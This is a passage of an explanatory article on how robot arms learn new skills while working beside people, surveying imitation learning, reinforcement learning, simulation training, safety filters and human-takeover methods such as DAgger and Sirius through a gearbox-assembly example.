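# How robots can learn new skills at work while staying safe and predictable to people

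## What it means for a robot to learn on the job

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which a machine acquires or improves a skill from data, instead of following movements an engineer has programmed. Most of this learning happens before the robot starts work. In on-the-job learning, the robot's behaviour changes because of experience it gathers while working, often beside people who have grown used to how it moves.

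A robot arm on a bench in a gearbox factory might take gears from a tray and push each one onto a shaft while a worker within its reach refills the tray and fits covers. If the factory switches to a gear with a narrower hole, the arm has to learn to fit it. Researchers have built arms for much the same job. In *Flexible Gear Assembly With Visual Servoing and Force Feedback* (Ming, Bargmann and colleagues, 2023), the arm worked to a tolerance of 0.3 mm and took about 15 seconds on average to find the right place and insert the gear. In *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), a real arm fitted two gears onto their shafts while a person stood ready to take over.

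### From a script to a policy

An ordinary factory arm does not learn. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which an engineer specifies a fixed sequence of positions and the arm replays it with little feedback from its sensors. This works well while every gear lies in the same spot, but if one lies two millimetres to the left, the arm still goes to the old spot.

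A learning robot arm uses a policy, a learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) writes the policy as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$. The robot's input at time $t$, $o_t$, consists of camera images, a written instruction and joint readings. $A_t$ is a short sequence of upcoming movements, and the policy assigns a probability to each possible sequence, given $o_t$.

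The factory could train a policy for the new gear by having someone steer the arm through the job a few dozen times and recording each run. Each recording is called a demonstration, and training a policy to copy the person's actions is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, imitation learning adjusts the policy so that, in each recorded situation, it becomes more likely to make the movement the person made.

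In reinforcement learning (RL), a robot learns by trial and error. An engineer defines a reward, a number that scores what happens. For example, the robot might gain one point for seating a gear and lose points for using excessive force. It tries different movements, and training makes those that led to higher total reward more likely. Trying actions whose results the robot does not yet know is called exploration.

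People can also step in partway through a task. A supervisor watches the robot, and when the gear starts to jam, she takes control and frees it. Her intervention stops the mistake and leaves a recording of how to recover from the kind of situation the policy handles badly.

Many recent systems start from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Its developers train it first on images and text from the web, then on recordings from robots. Most VLAs from 2025 and 2026 have 3 to 7 billion parameters, according to Kadam and Parsa. If the factory starts from such a model, it doesn't have to teach the arm from scratch what "the small gear on the left" refers to.

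An arm with all that training still needs to learn at work, mostly because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it now meets. If someone bumps the camera above the bench, for example, every image changes a little. Kadam and Parsa report that two well-known VLAs succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard scenes of LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, but never succeeded after testers moved the objects slightly. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which alters the same tasks in seven ways, a new camera angle or a new starting pose for the arm cut success from about 95% to under 30%.

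Newer models handle changed conditions better, but unevenly. One model that *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluates scores 96.75% on the standard tasks, 80.03% across the altered ones, and 60.77% when the arm starts from an unfamiliar pose. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) scores 96.2% with unfamiliar starting poses but only 58.4% when the objects are arranged differently. These results come from simulations, and a factory can prevent some changes by bolting down its camera and controlling its lighting. But the new gear is an unavoidable change that the old training data did not contain.

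### Learning before the job and learning on it

The factory could train the arm entirely before deployment. Its engineers would collect recordings of the new gear, train a policy, test it and install it, and the arm would follow that policy until they replaced it. Kim and colleagues at the robot maker Neuromeka did something close to this on an electric-motor production line. They trained controllers on less than 20 minutes of real-world data per task, including corrections gathered after early versions had failed. The robot then worked without a fence for 5 hours and 10 minutes, slowing or stopping when people came near, and failed in 2 of 324 cable insertions. The company was testing its own system, and the test lasted less than one shift, but it does show that a robot doesn't always have to learn while it works to handle a part of the job that changes.

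*SOP* (2026), a system from the robot maker AgiBot, is at the other end. A group of robots sends recordings of its work, including any human interventions, to a central computer that trains continuously. Updated policies typically reach the robots within seconds to tens of seconds, and each robot switches over at a safe point, such as between attempts. A robot on the gearbox bench might therefore fit the ninth gear with one policy and the tenth with another.

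In a less obvious, intermediate case, *VLRLA* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged but gives it a memory of earlier attempts and the rewards they earned, so the robot acts differently as the memory fills up. This also counts as on-the-job learning because the definition is based on behaviour. An inspector who confirmed that the arm's parameters had not changed since Monday would still not know whether it moved the same way.

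### Safe, and still not what the worker expected

People want the arm to be physically safe, causing no injury or damage. They also want it to do the job in the way its co-workers expect.

Suppose that for months the arm has seated each gear and then withdrawn to the right, and that the worker uses this moment to reach into the tray. While learning the new gear, the arm picks up a quicker routine in which it swings back to the left, over the tray, to fetch the next gear. It stays below its speed limit, and its force limits mean that a touch would not hurt anyone, so a check of speeds and forces would not reveal a problem. But the worker snatches her hand back and drops a gear, and from then on she waits for the arm to stop before she reaches for anything.

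Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) point out in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* that people treat any movement by another agent as purposeful and interpret it in context. An adult hands a cup to a small child differently than to another adult. A slow handover may be a warning that the bowl is hot, or a sign that the giver would rather keep it. People interpret the movements of machines that seem able to adapt in the same way. So when a robot arm changes its timing, the worker looks for a reason, though the arm may have changed only because the new timing earned a slightly higher reward.

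Safety and predictability affect each other. The worker plans her movements around how she expects the arm to move, and when she is wrong, her hand may be somewhere the safety engineers did not plan for. If the gripper holds a soldering iron instead of a gear, she could be burned. But neither requirement guarantees the other. An arm that slams down on the same spot every ten seconds is predictable but too dangerous to work next to.

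### Why learning makes both harder

To learn, a robot has to try actions whose results it doesn't know. The arm has no record of how the new gear behaves, so pressing harder might seat it or might chip a tooth. Eder and colleagues observe that RL has to go through undesirable actions as well as desirable ones, because the reward separates them only after the event. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) states that a robot using model-free RL, which works without a model of what its actions will cause, cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one.

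Imitation learning reduces this risk but does not remove it, because a robot never copies a demonstration exactly. If the arm grips a gear slightly askew, it ends up in a position that no demonstration covered, and its next movement is likely to be a little worse. *SOP* treats this build-up of small errors as a standing weakness of training on recordings alone. An arm in an unfamiliar position is trying actions with unknown results, even though nobody set it to explore.

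Engineers test a particular policy, $\pi_k$, but the policy changes as the robot learns. The arm's work with $\pi_k$ produces new data, and training on that data produces $\pi_{k+1}$, which the arm uses next. How far the test results for $\pi_k$ apply to $\pi_{k+1}$ depends on how much the behaviour has changed and where, and the size of the parameter update is a poor guide to that. Approving the demonstration a robot learns from doesn't show that the learned behaviour is safe either. Eder and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the person's, because it gripped the pendulum differently and had a different build. A safety assessor who had approved the human's movement would not have assessed the movement the robot made.

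The last difficulty is that much of what people expect is never written down. The engineer's reward covers seated gears and force but has no term for the tray, because the worker never told anyone that she reaches in when the arm withdraws. She may not have noticed the habit until it stopped working. Gu and colleagues note that current methods depend on people to specify the signals that guide training, and are designed on the assumption that those people understand the dangers. Demonstrations do capture some unwritten rules, because a considerate demonstrator steers around a colleague's hands. But the recording doesn't show which detours were made for the colleague and which were just the demonstrator's way of moving, so a policy trained on it may drop the ones that matter.

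### How researchers posed the problem in 2014 and 2023

Researchers foresaw most of this before VLAs existed. The paper by Eder and two colleagues grew out of a workshop at the University of Bristol and dealt with "robotic co-workers" that learn tasks by watching people. Until then, factories had mostly kept people safe by fencing robots off. A robot can't work alongside people from behind a fence, and it is much harder to show that a robot is harmless than to show that a fence works. TS 15066, the technical specification then in preparation for such robots, called for assessors to examine the hardware, software, workplace and task in finished form, and assumed they could foresee every hazard. Eder and colleagues thought this "inherently at odds" with teaching a robot new tasks on the spot. In their setting, the operator defines the task, teaches the robot and is the person most exposed if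 something goes wrong.

The paper proposed moving part of the safety check to when the robot is running. A monitor would compare what the robot is doing with a set of formal requirements and block any violation. It would have to check only the behaviour the robot has actually adopted, not the huge number of behaviours it could adopt. But somebody must first put each requirement into a form that a program can test, which seems feasible for a force limit and much less so for the worker's habit with the tray. For expectations, the paper instead suggested giving the robot a model of how people act and signals, such as the direction of its gaze, that show what it is about to do. It also considered teaching the robot in a virtual workplace first, but noted that the method it reviewed would need a separate model of each person the robot was to work with. By its own account, the paper raised more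 questions than it answered.

Nine years later, Gu and colleagues divided the problem into three stages, by analogy with a growing child. In safe exploration, the robot learns how its surroundings work without harming anyone, as an infant does while its parents watch. In safety value alignment, it learns what the people around it want and what they would object to. In safe collaboration, it works with them towards a shared goal. At every stage, they wanted the person to correct the robot, and the robot to ask questions, explain its choices and perhaps make a hesitant gesture when unsure. They listed several obstacles: people give wrong signals, sometimes on purpose; their time is expensive; a robot's internal state is hard to display; and a method that works in a known, stable setting may fail in an uncertain one.

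The staging suits an infant better than the arm on the bench, because the arm has to explore the new gear while it is already working with someone. Both papers are proposals and include no experiments of their own. They are still useful as statements of the problem, which remains open. In November 2026, Kadam and Parsa listed among the field's unanswered questions whether a VLA can improve safely from its own experience, across many tasks and robots, with little human supervision.

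Researchers and companies have since taken up five main views of how to go about it, and real systems often mix them.

- Train elsewhere and release fixed versions: engineers teach the arm the new gear away from the worker, test the result, and install a policy that stays the same until the next release.
- Learn under a person who can take over: the arm works with the new gear straight away while a supervisor watches, and her interventions become its training data.
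- Learn by trial across a deployed fleet: many arms try the new gear in real workplaces, and what any one of them finds out improves the policy they all share.
- Learn only inside enforced limits: the arm may try what it likes with the gear so long as a separate layer, called a safety filter, changes any action that would break a safety limit.
- Learn what people expect: the arm treats the worker's habits and preferences as part of the task, so that it learns to keep clear of the tray as well as to seat the gear.

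## The case for training elsewhere and releasing fixed versions

The factory could train the arm in simulation instead of letting it practise on the new gear beside the worker. Its engineers would build a simulation of the bench, where a simulated arm could chip as many gears as it needed to while learning. Once the policy worked, they would install it on the real arm, which would then work beside the worker without learning further.

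The plainest argument for training robots in simulation is that they can do damage while learning. NVIDIA, which makes simulation software for robots, says that teaching four-legged robots to climb real stairs can wreck the robots and their surroundings. Simulation also gives robots far more practice. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, note that one simulator can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) reports training runs with about a million simulated robots in parallel, a number no factory could match with real ones.

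Installing a fixed policy also ends exploration. During RL training, a policy picks its movements partly at random so that it keeps trying variations. Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *InsertAnything*, removed this randomness when they moved a simulation-trained policy to a real arm. The arm made the average movement the policy proposed for each situation, while still reacting to the forces at its fingertips. The policy had practised only on a simulated hexagonal peg, and it succeeded in 95.0% of attempts across eight real insertion tasks that were new to it. That is about the best recent result for this view, though the arm started each attempt with the part already in its gripper, and a person had guided it by hand to calibrate where the hole was.

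Numbered versions also make it easier to investigate a fault and return to an earlier policy. If two arms chip gears on the same day and engineers see in the log that both ran version 12, they can load that version, feed it the recorded camera images, and put version 11 back that evening. A factory that needs legal approval can submit a specific version. A continuously learning system can save copies of its policies too, but nobody will have tested most of them before they ran.

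Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* is the clearest statement of this view from a company with robots at work. The company, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, wants its software to cover more situations over time "while not degrading performance in all other situations", so it tests every software change in simulation and on hardware before customers receive it.

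### SafeDojo: practising inside a video model

*SafeDojo* (2026), from Peking University and four other institutions, describes training a VLA to work around obstacles. The VLA practises inside a world model, a network that predicts what the camera would show if the robot made a given movement.

1. The team records 1,500 runs in an ordinary physics simulator for each group of four tasks, half of them with a collision. It trains the world model on these runs, so that from the current view and the next eight movements it predicts the next eight video frames.
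2. The team trains two small scoring networks. One looks at a predicted frame and estimates whether the task has succeeded. The other takes the world model's internal summary of the scene, plus the eight proposed movements, and estimates the chance of touching an obstacle at each step.
3. The VLA, which has already learned from collision-free demonstrations, proposes 16 attempts from the same starting view, and the world model plays each of them out.
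4. Attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, its average success score, and a cost $c_i$, the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. Averaging only the worst moments stops a brief collision from disappearing in a long, otherwise clean run.
5. Training makes an attempt more likely if it has a high combined score $\hat{A}_i = \hat{A}^r_i - \eta \hat{A}^c_i$. Here $\hat{A}^r_i$ and $\hat{A}^c_i$ measure how far the attempt's reward and cost lie above the average of the 16, in standard deviations, and $\eta$ is the price of contact. The method sets a cost limit, a cap on average harm, of 0.2. When the average predicted cost exceeds it, $\eta$ rises, and otherwise $\eta$ falls.

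The team tested the result on SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to the LIBERO tasks. With obstacles close to the target object, the policy completed the task without touching them in 53.25% of attempts, up from 39.00% before this training. SafeVLA, an earlier method that also works under a cost limit but has no world model, reached 45.00%. One SafeVLA policy went through 4,282 unsafe attempts during training, while SafeDojo used 750 for each group of tasks. When the team moved the obstacles to positions that SafeDojo had not trained on, its lead shrank to 0.12 percentage points (49.62% against 49.50%).

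The team ran five tabletop tasks ten times each on real Franka arms, which are common in research, with a box in the way. SafeDojo's policy completed 38 of the 50 attempts, 35 of them without touching the box. The policy it started from completed 10, 5 of them without touching the box. WoVR and WMPO, two earlier methods that also practise in a world model but don't penalize contact, completed 33 and 26 attempts, but only 11 and 9 of those were free of contact. So practice in a world model makes a robot better at the task, but the robot seems to learn to avoid the box only if training penalizes contact.

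Ten attempts per task is a small sample, and the paper urges caution. The robot also needed 50 real, collision-free demonstrations per task, so "training elsewhere" still included some time on real hardware. More basically, the contact score records only whether contact occurred. It treats a light touch and a hard hit the same and does not measure force, which matters when an arm has to press a gear onto a shaft. The cost limit also applies to predicted contacts. The chosen policy's average predicted cost was 0.101, well under the limit of 0.2, but the paper states that this does not establish that the deployed robot stays within a limit. It recommends adding runtime monitoring and human oversight.

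### CBF-RL: training with a safety filter, then removing it

SafeDojo learns what to avoid from recorded collisions, whereas *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues at Caltech, 2025) starts from a limit that an engineer writes down, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle. A safety filter enforces this limit using a control barrier function, a formula that restricts how fast the robot may approach a danger as the distance shrinks. Such filters normally stay on the robot permanently, but *CBF-RL* uses one during simulated training so that the policy learns the limit and can work without the filter afterwards.

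At each training step, the policy proposes a velocity $v^{\text{policy}}$. If that would break the limit, the filter substitutes the nearest velocity that respects it, $v^{\text{safe}}$, and the simulated robot moves at $v^{\text{safe}}$. The reward then includes the term

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|v^{\text{policy}} - v^{\text{safe}}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1,$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the penalty grows. The term is zero when the filter had nothing to change and sinks towards −1 as the correction gets bigger. A second term penalises the proposal by the amount it broke the limit. The policy therefore earns most by proposing velocities that need no correction.

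To find out which parts matter, the team trained four versions on a toy problem in which a simulated disc crosses a flat field of obstacles, then tested each version in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training included | Success with the filter still on | Success with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

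Without the filter, the policy that trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy that had never had one, because the filter had done the steering and the policy never had to learn it. Most of the learning seems to come from the penalty, since the two policies trained with it scored 92.7% and 91.9%, too close to tell apart with 1,000 layouts. The filter made a clearer difference when the team added random disturbances to the motion. The policy trained with both then scored 91.7%, compared with 87.6% for the one trained with the penalty alone.

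Removing the filter still raises failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000. Yang and colleagues accept the increase because a humanoid has little computing power to spare and its noisy sensors make a filter unreliable. Those reasons are weaker for an arm bolted to a bench, so engineers could train the arm this way and leave the filter on.

The team also tested the method on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot, with no filter and no further training. The robot slowed and steered around obstacles even when the operator's command would have driven it into them. It climbed stairs without seeing them, by sensing the movement of its own joints. On steps 30 cm high, a policy trained without the method caught its feet and stumbled, while the CBF-RL policy went up and down. The paper gives no success rates for these demonstrations, so the only measure of how well a policy keeps to the limit without the filter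 comes from the toy problem.

### The gap between simulation and reality

Both methods train a policy in a simulated world. Roboticists call the difference between that world and the real one the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish it from the performance gap, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, where $J$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in each world. A simulator can be wrong about many things without hurting a policy, as long as the policy doesn't depend on them.

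A policy that fits parts together depends on how the simulator handles touch. Real materials deform when pressed, friction changes with speed, and a part can stick, slip and stick again. Simulators replace this with a few contact points and a simplified friction rule so that they can run fast enough.

*A Balanced Data Diet* shows how uneven the effect can be. It covers policies trained for three assembly jobs and run on the same type of real arm. Meshing a gear with its neighbours worked in 96% of simulated attempts and 47 of 50 real ones. Inserting a rod worked in 93% of simulated attempts but only 30 of 49 real ones, and screwing a nut onto a bolt worked in 89% of simulated attempts but only 18 of 48 real ones.

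Those drops remained even though the team had already reduced one known source of the gap. An earlier system, whose set-up the team built on, had given the simulated gripper pads a friction coefficient of 100. Pads that sticky hold a part even when the gripper has caught it badly, so the policy can learn grasps that would fail on real pads. The team used a value of 2 for all its own training runs. It also tried 1.5, 1 and 0.5, but the policy didn't learn reliably with those values. The final friction value is therefore a compromise between realism and reliable learning. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting errors like this one, and can then endanger people nearby when moved to a real robot.

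The claim that a fixed version is a tested version is weaker if the tests are simulated. In *Zero-shot Sim2Real Transfer for Magnet-Based Tactile Sensor on Insertion Tasks* (2025), researchers left out parts of their method for matching simulated touch readings to real ones and compared the resulting policies. Every policy succeeded more than 80% of the time in simulation, but success on the real robot ranged from 0 to 90%. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) treats the gap between simulation and reality as a problem for safety evidence as well as performance, because a small error in friction or force can turn a correct action into a hazard.

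Developers accept that real tests are necessary. Popular Science's *Watch Spot the robot dog nail a triple backflip* quotes Kumar, a Boston Dynamics engineer, as saying that whatever works in simulation "never works the first time" on hardware. The RAI Institute, Boston Dynamics' research partner, calls the transfer from simulation to hardware one of the most challenging aspects of using reinforcement learning in robotics.

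The gap seems to be narrowing for insertion. The policy in *Play2Perfect* (2026) succeeded in 10 of 10 real insertions with 10 mm of clearance but only 6 of 10 with 0.5 mm. Ma and colleagues report real insertions with 0.02 mm of clearance. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but sensing may explain part of the difference in results. *Play2Perfect* tracks the part by camera, and the view is often blocked just as the part goes in, whereas Ma and colleagues' arm senses contact.

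Better touch sensing would not make the simulated worker more realistic. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators usually represent people as simple agents with preset movements and basic reactions. An engineer would have to know that the worker at the gearbox bench reaches into the tray when the arm withdraws, and program that habit into the simulation. Otherwise, the arm would make its first mistake about the tray while working with the real person.

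### A corrected mistake that keeps coming back

Suppose version 12 makes the arm swing back over the tray whenever the tray is slightly askew. The worker stops the arm, straightens the tray and restarts the arm. A fixed policy depends only on its training data, so her correction doesn't change it, and the arm will swing back over the tray the next time the tray is askew.

An arm that fits a gear every 15 seconds fits 1,920 in an eight-hour shift. If the tray is askew for one gear in 200, the worker faces the same mistake nearly ten times a shift, and almost 200 times in the twenty shifts before a monthly update. All other arms running version 12 make it too. The repetition helps a little, because after a day or two she knows when to expect the swing and keeps her hand back. But she has then built a habit around a fault, and the version that fixes it will surprise her.

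### The reply: collect, retrain, check, release

Defenders of fixed versions answer that a version need not last long. Boston Dynamics describes the cycle it used for the learned part of Spot's walking software:

- **Collect.** A fleet of test robots runs day and night, more than 2,000 hours a week in total, on stairs, various floors and in simulated weather. Engineers review the logs for falls and other trouble.
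- **Retrain.** The engineers recreate in simulation every such failure that the simulator can reproduce. Some go into the training set and some into the test set. A new policy then comes out of more than a million simulated runs.
- **Check.** The new policy has to do better in the scenarios it was meant to fix and no worse in hundreds of others. Then it goes onto the test fleet.
- **Release.** After thousands of hours of simulated and real running, customers receive the policy in a software update.

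The company reports that Spot now falls less often, even on very slick surfaces, but it is judging its own product and gives no before-and-after fall rates. The previous controller already went hundreds of hours between falls, so a fleet of this size is needed to record enough falls to compare two versions. A factory with three robot arms would have to rely on the manufacturer for that comparison.

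The release cycle can also use data from the robots' work, and when it does, it is a slow form of on-the-job learning. It differs from continuous updating in when people find out whether the new policy is any good. In AgiBot's *SOP*, updates reach the robots almost at once, so the first real trial of $\pi_{k+1}$ is the next piece of work. In the release cycle, $\pi_k$ stays in use until $\pi_{k+1}$ has passed a test that it could have failed. The worker has to keep avoiding the old mistake in the meantime, but the change arrives on a known date, so someone can warn her and watch the robot's first hour with the new policy.

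The check can miss changes it doesn't measure. Retraining can alter movements that had nothing to do with the fault, and a test that counts seated gears would pass an arm that now withdraws to the left. Boston Dynamics' cycle also depends on reproducing the failure in simulation, which is feasible for a slip on a wet floor but much harder for a worker who snatches her hand away. Kim and colleagues avoided that problem on their motor line by adding corrections from the real robot to the training data. This requires no simulator, but someone has to be beside the robot to make the corrections.

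## The case for learning under a person who can take over

When the worker at the gearbox bench stopped the arm and straightened the tray, version 12 learned nothing from it. Some researchers favour a kind of apprenticeship, in which a supervisor takes over at such moments and the arm learns from what she does. Her corrections ensure the work gets done, and she should have less to correct over time.

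Liu and colleagues had a robot arm fit gears while a person stood ready to take over. They wanted the robot's own policy to succeed more often and the person to spend less time in control. With the person's help, their robots completed every task.

### Why a copying robot drifts

The method began as a fix for the build-up of small errors in plain imitation learning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much this can cost. Suppose the policy departs from the expert's choice with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert meets. If mistakes had no after-effects, a task of $T$ steps would contain $T\epsilon$ of them on average. But the robot may get every remaining step wrong once a mistake has taken it outside its demonstrations. Mistakes can then grow with the square of the task's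 length, and the guarantee for plain copying is only

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected total cost, each step costs at most 1, and $\pi^*$ is the expert. An arm that makes 10 movements a second for 15 seconds has $T = 150$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the arm would average 0.15 mistakes per gear if mistakes had no after-effects, but the upper bound on the extra cost is 22.5. Mistakes compound this badly in few real jobs, though Ross and colleagues cite problems in which the cost does grow this way.

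Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The robot runs its current policy, and for every situation it reaches, the expert supplies the action she would have taken. Those answers join all the earlier data, a new policy trains on the whole collection, and the robot runs that policy next. Over several rounds, the data comes to cover the situations the robot gets itself into. The guarantee improves to

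$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy across all the situations visited, and $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with the length of the task. The number $u$ is the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert acts from then on. If she can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and mistakes add up without compounding. A gear gripped askew is a mistake of this kind. A chipped tooth is not, because nothing she does afterwards will mend it, and if $u$ is as large as $T$, DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying.

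Later theory has weakened the argument from compounding errors. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the total error from plain copying can also grow in proportion to $T$, if training raises the probability of the expert's recorded actions and the robot uses the same network at every step. The proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and that the network could in principle reproduce her behaviour exactly. Under those assumptions, asking the expert for more answers brings no general improvement. The second assumption is doubtful for an arm whose supervisor sees things its cameras miss. Foster and colleagues think interactive teaching probably does help in practice and that current theory is too coarse to explain why. The case for interactive teaching therefore depends more on experiments than on the $T^2$ bound.

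### Letting the person decide when to take over

DAgger creates a lot of work for the expert. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a 30-second task with 20 commands a second leaves her 600 situations to label after every run, and she has to guess the right movement for each. In one version of DAgger, the expert and the policy share control live, and the system decides at random whose action goes to the motors at each step. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that a person steering this way feels a lag and changes how she steers, so the robot learns from distorted examples.

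HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, lets the person decide when to take over and when to return control. The robot runs until she sees it heading into danger. She then takes over, steers it back to safety and keeps sole control until she hands it back. Only her actions during the takeover are added to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tried this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Over five test layouts, a policy trained by plain copying left the road six times and collided once, one trained with DAgger left the road once and collided once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Five layouts are too few to be conclusive, and the researchers treat the result only as a reason for more testing. They also warn that the method does not suit work in which the person can't quickly recognise and react to danger.

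A log of takeovers can also help engineers find where a policy is still weak. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks on the same data, used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, and set a threshold based on the level of uncertainty when the person took over. In simulation, cars that started in situations above the threshold collided about 12 times as often as those that started below it.

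HG-DAgger discards everything the robot did by itself. Mandlekar and colleagues saw a risk that a policy retrained without that data would change its behaviour in parts of the task it used to do well, and then fail where nobody has corrected it. Their method, intervention-weighted regression, keeps both kinds of data and draws half of every training batch from each. The robot learns to handle the difficult moments from the interventions, while its own data keeps the policy close to its earlier behaviour. A worker nearby might also see the arm's movements change less between updates, although the researchers did not measure this.

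The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks. In the first, an arm threads a rod through a ring, and its starting policy succeeded 58.0% of the time. Three rounds of intervention-weighted regression raised this to 87.3%, compared with 75.3% for HG-DAgger. Training on the same amount of human data from complete demonstrations gave 76.7%, so interventions helped no more than ordinary demonstrations until training gave them extra weight. When the researchers applied their weighting to the data collected with HG-DAgger, success again reached 87.3%, which suggests that the gain came from how training used the data. In the second task, three operators taught an arm to load a coffee machine, and success averaged 87.5% for the weighted method, 69.6% for HG-DAgger and 64.9% for complete demonstrations.

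### Sirius: learning while the work goes on

Liu and colleagues' system, Sirius, applies these ideas to a robot that is doing its job. They treat the person and the robot as a team with a single policy:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) = I_H(s_t)\,\pi_H(\cdot \mid s_t) + \big(1 - I_H(s_t)\big)\,\pi_R(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $\pi_R$ is the robot's policy, and $\pi_H$ is the person's way of acting, which has no explicit formula. The switch $I_H$ equals 1 while the person is in control and 0 otherwise, so their commands are never blended. The average value of $I_H$ is the share of the work the person does, which Sirius is designed to reduce.

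After a warm-up on 30 to 80 demonstrations, two processes run in parallel. In the deployment thread, the robot works with its latest finished policy while the operator watches, and the system stores what both of them do. In the learning thread, a computer trains the next policy on the data from earlier rounds. At the end of the round, the system loads the new policy onto the robot and sends the new data to the computer. The robot's policy stays the same within a round, so the operator can know when to expect a change.

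Sirius sorts the stored data into four classes: demonstrations, the robot's own actions, interventions, and "pre-interventions", which are the last 15 robot actions before each takeover. Those 15 actions last about two seconds, roughly the time the operator took to react, so the robot was probably already going wrong. Each sample of class $c$ then gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)},$$

where $P(c)$ is the class's actual share of the data and $P^*(c)$ is the share it should have in training. Liu and colleagues set $P^*$ to one half for interventions and to zero for pre-interventions. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the robot's own actions get whatever is left.

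Suppose the gear arm has stored 10,000 samples. The last column of the table gives the weights that intervention-weighted regression would assign to the same data. This method treats all samples except interventions as one class.

| Class | Samples | $P(c)$ | $P^*(c)$ | Weight in Sirius | Weight in intervention-weighted regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.54 |
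| Robot | 7,000 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Intervention | 700 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Pre-intervention | 300 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |

Sirius trains the arm by giving each moment of the supervisor freeing a jammed gear about 17 times as much weight as a moment of the arm's ordinary work. It gives no weight to the two seconds in which the gear was jamming, whereas intervention-weighted regression would still train the arm to repeat what it did then.

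The same arithmetic applies to the swing over the tray. If the supervisor stops it, the start of the swing drops out of training and her own movement takes its place, so no one has to write a rule about trays. But if she lets the swing pass because the gear still ends up on its shaft, the swing enters the data as ordinary robot work with a weight of 0.43, and training makes it more likely, as if she had approved it.

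Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a square nut over a column and hanging a wrench on a hook, and two real ones, fitting the gears and packing coffee pods into a drawer. After three rounds, they tested each policy without human help. Sirius performed best on all four tasks and outperformed the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real hardware. The 27% comes from 32 trials per method on each real task, after a short try-out to choose the best of five saved versions. The team trained each method only once for those trials, so some of the gain may be luck.

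The share of interventions also fell from round to round on all four tasks, and by more than with intervention-weighted regression. In ten consecutive gear runs at the start, the operator stepped in often and for long stretches, but by the third round she hardly had to. Each task had only one operator, who may have grown more tolerant of the robot, but the policies also improved when they ran alone, so tolerance can't be the whole explanation. The operator still has to watch constantly, so the falling share does not give her time for other work.

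A robot that records all its work soon has more data than it can usefully train on. By the third round, the nut task had over 3,000 recorded runs and the wrench task over 1,600. Liu and colleagues capped the store at 500 runs, about 15% and 30% of the total, and compared five rules for what to delete. Deleting the runs with the fewest human interventions worked at least as well as keeping everything, and training reached a 90% success rate about twice as fast. The other four rules, which included deleting the oldest runs first and deleting at random, did worse. A factory whose tasks resemble these two simulated ones could therefore delete most of the recordings in which no one intervened.

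### The teacher's faults

One objection is that the robot will copy its supervisor's bad habits and never do better than she does. DAgger's guarantee is measured against the expert's performance, so it covers only a policy nearly as good as hers. The robot could do better, but the training doesn't aim for that. A gear factory might be content with an arm that matched a competent worker, so the copied habits are the more serious problem there.

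*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which training on corrections made a robot worse at its task. Nearly all of the team work at AgiBot, the company behind *SOP*. They started with a VLA that plugged in a phone charger in 90.0% of attempts, then trained it further with DAgger on an operator's corrections, and its success rate fell to 63.3%. They think raw corrections are too inconsistent for a policy to copy directly. An operator who rescues a bad approach to the socket may take a slightly different route each time, and an average of those routes is too imprecise for a job with millimetre tolerances.

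Two systems from autumn 2026 try to learn something from a correction other than the movement itself.

### Learning the reason for a correction

Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, have the person describe what the robot should have done differently when she takes over. On the gearbox bench, the supervisor might stop the swing and say "keep clear of the tray on the way back". The system would then turn this into a reusable rule:

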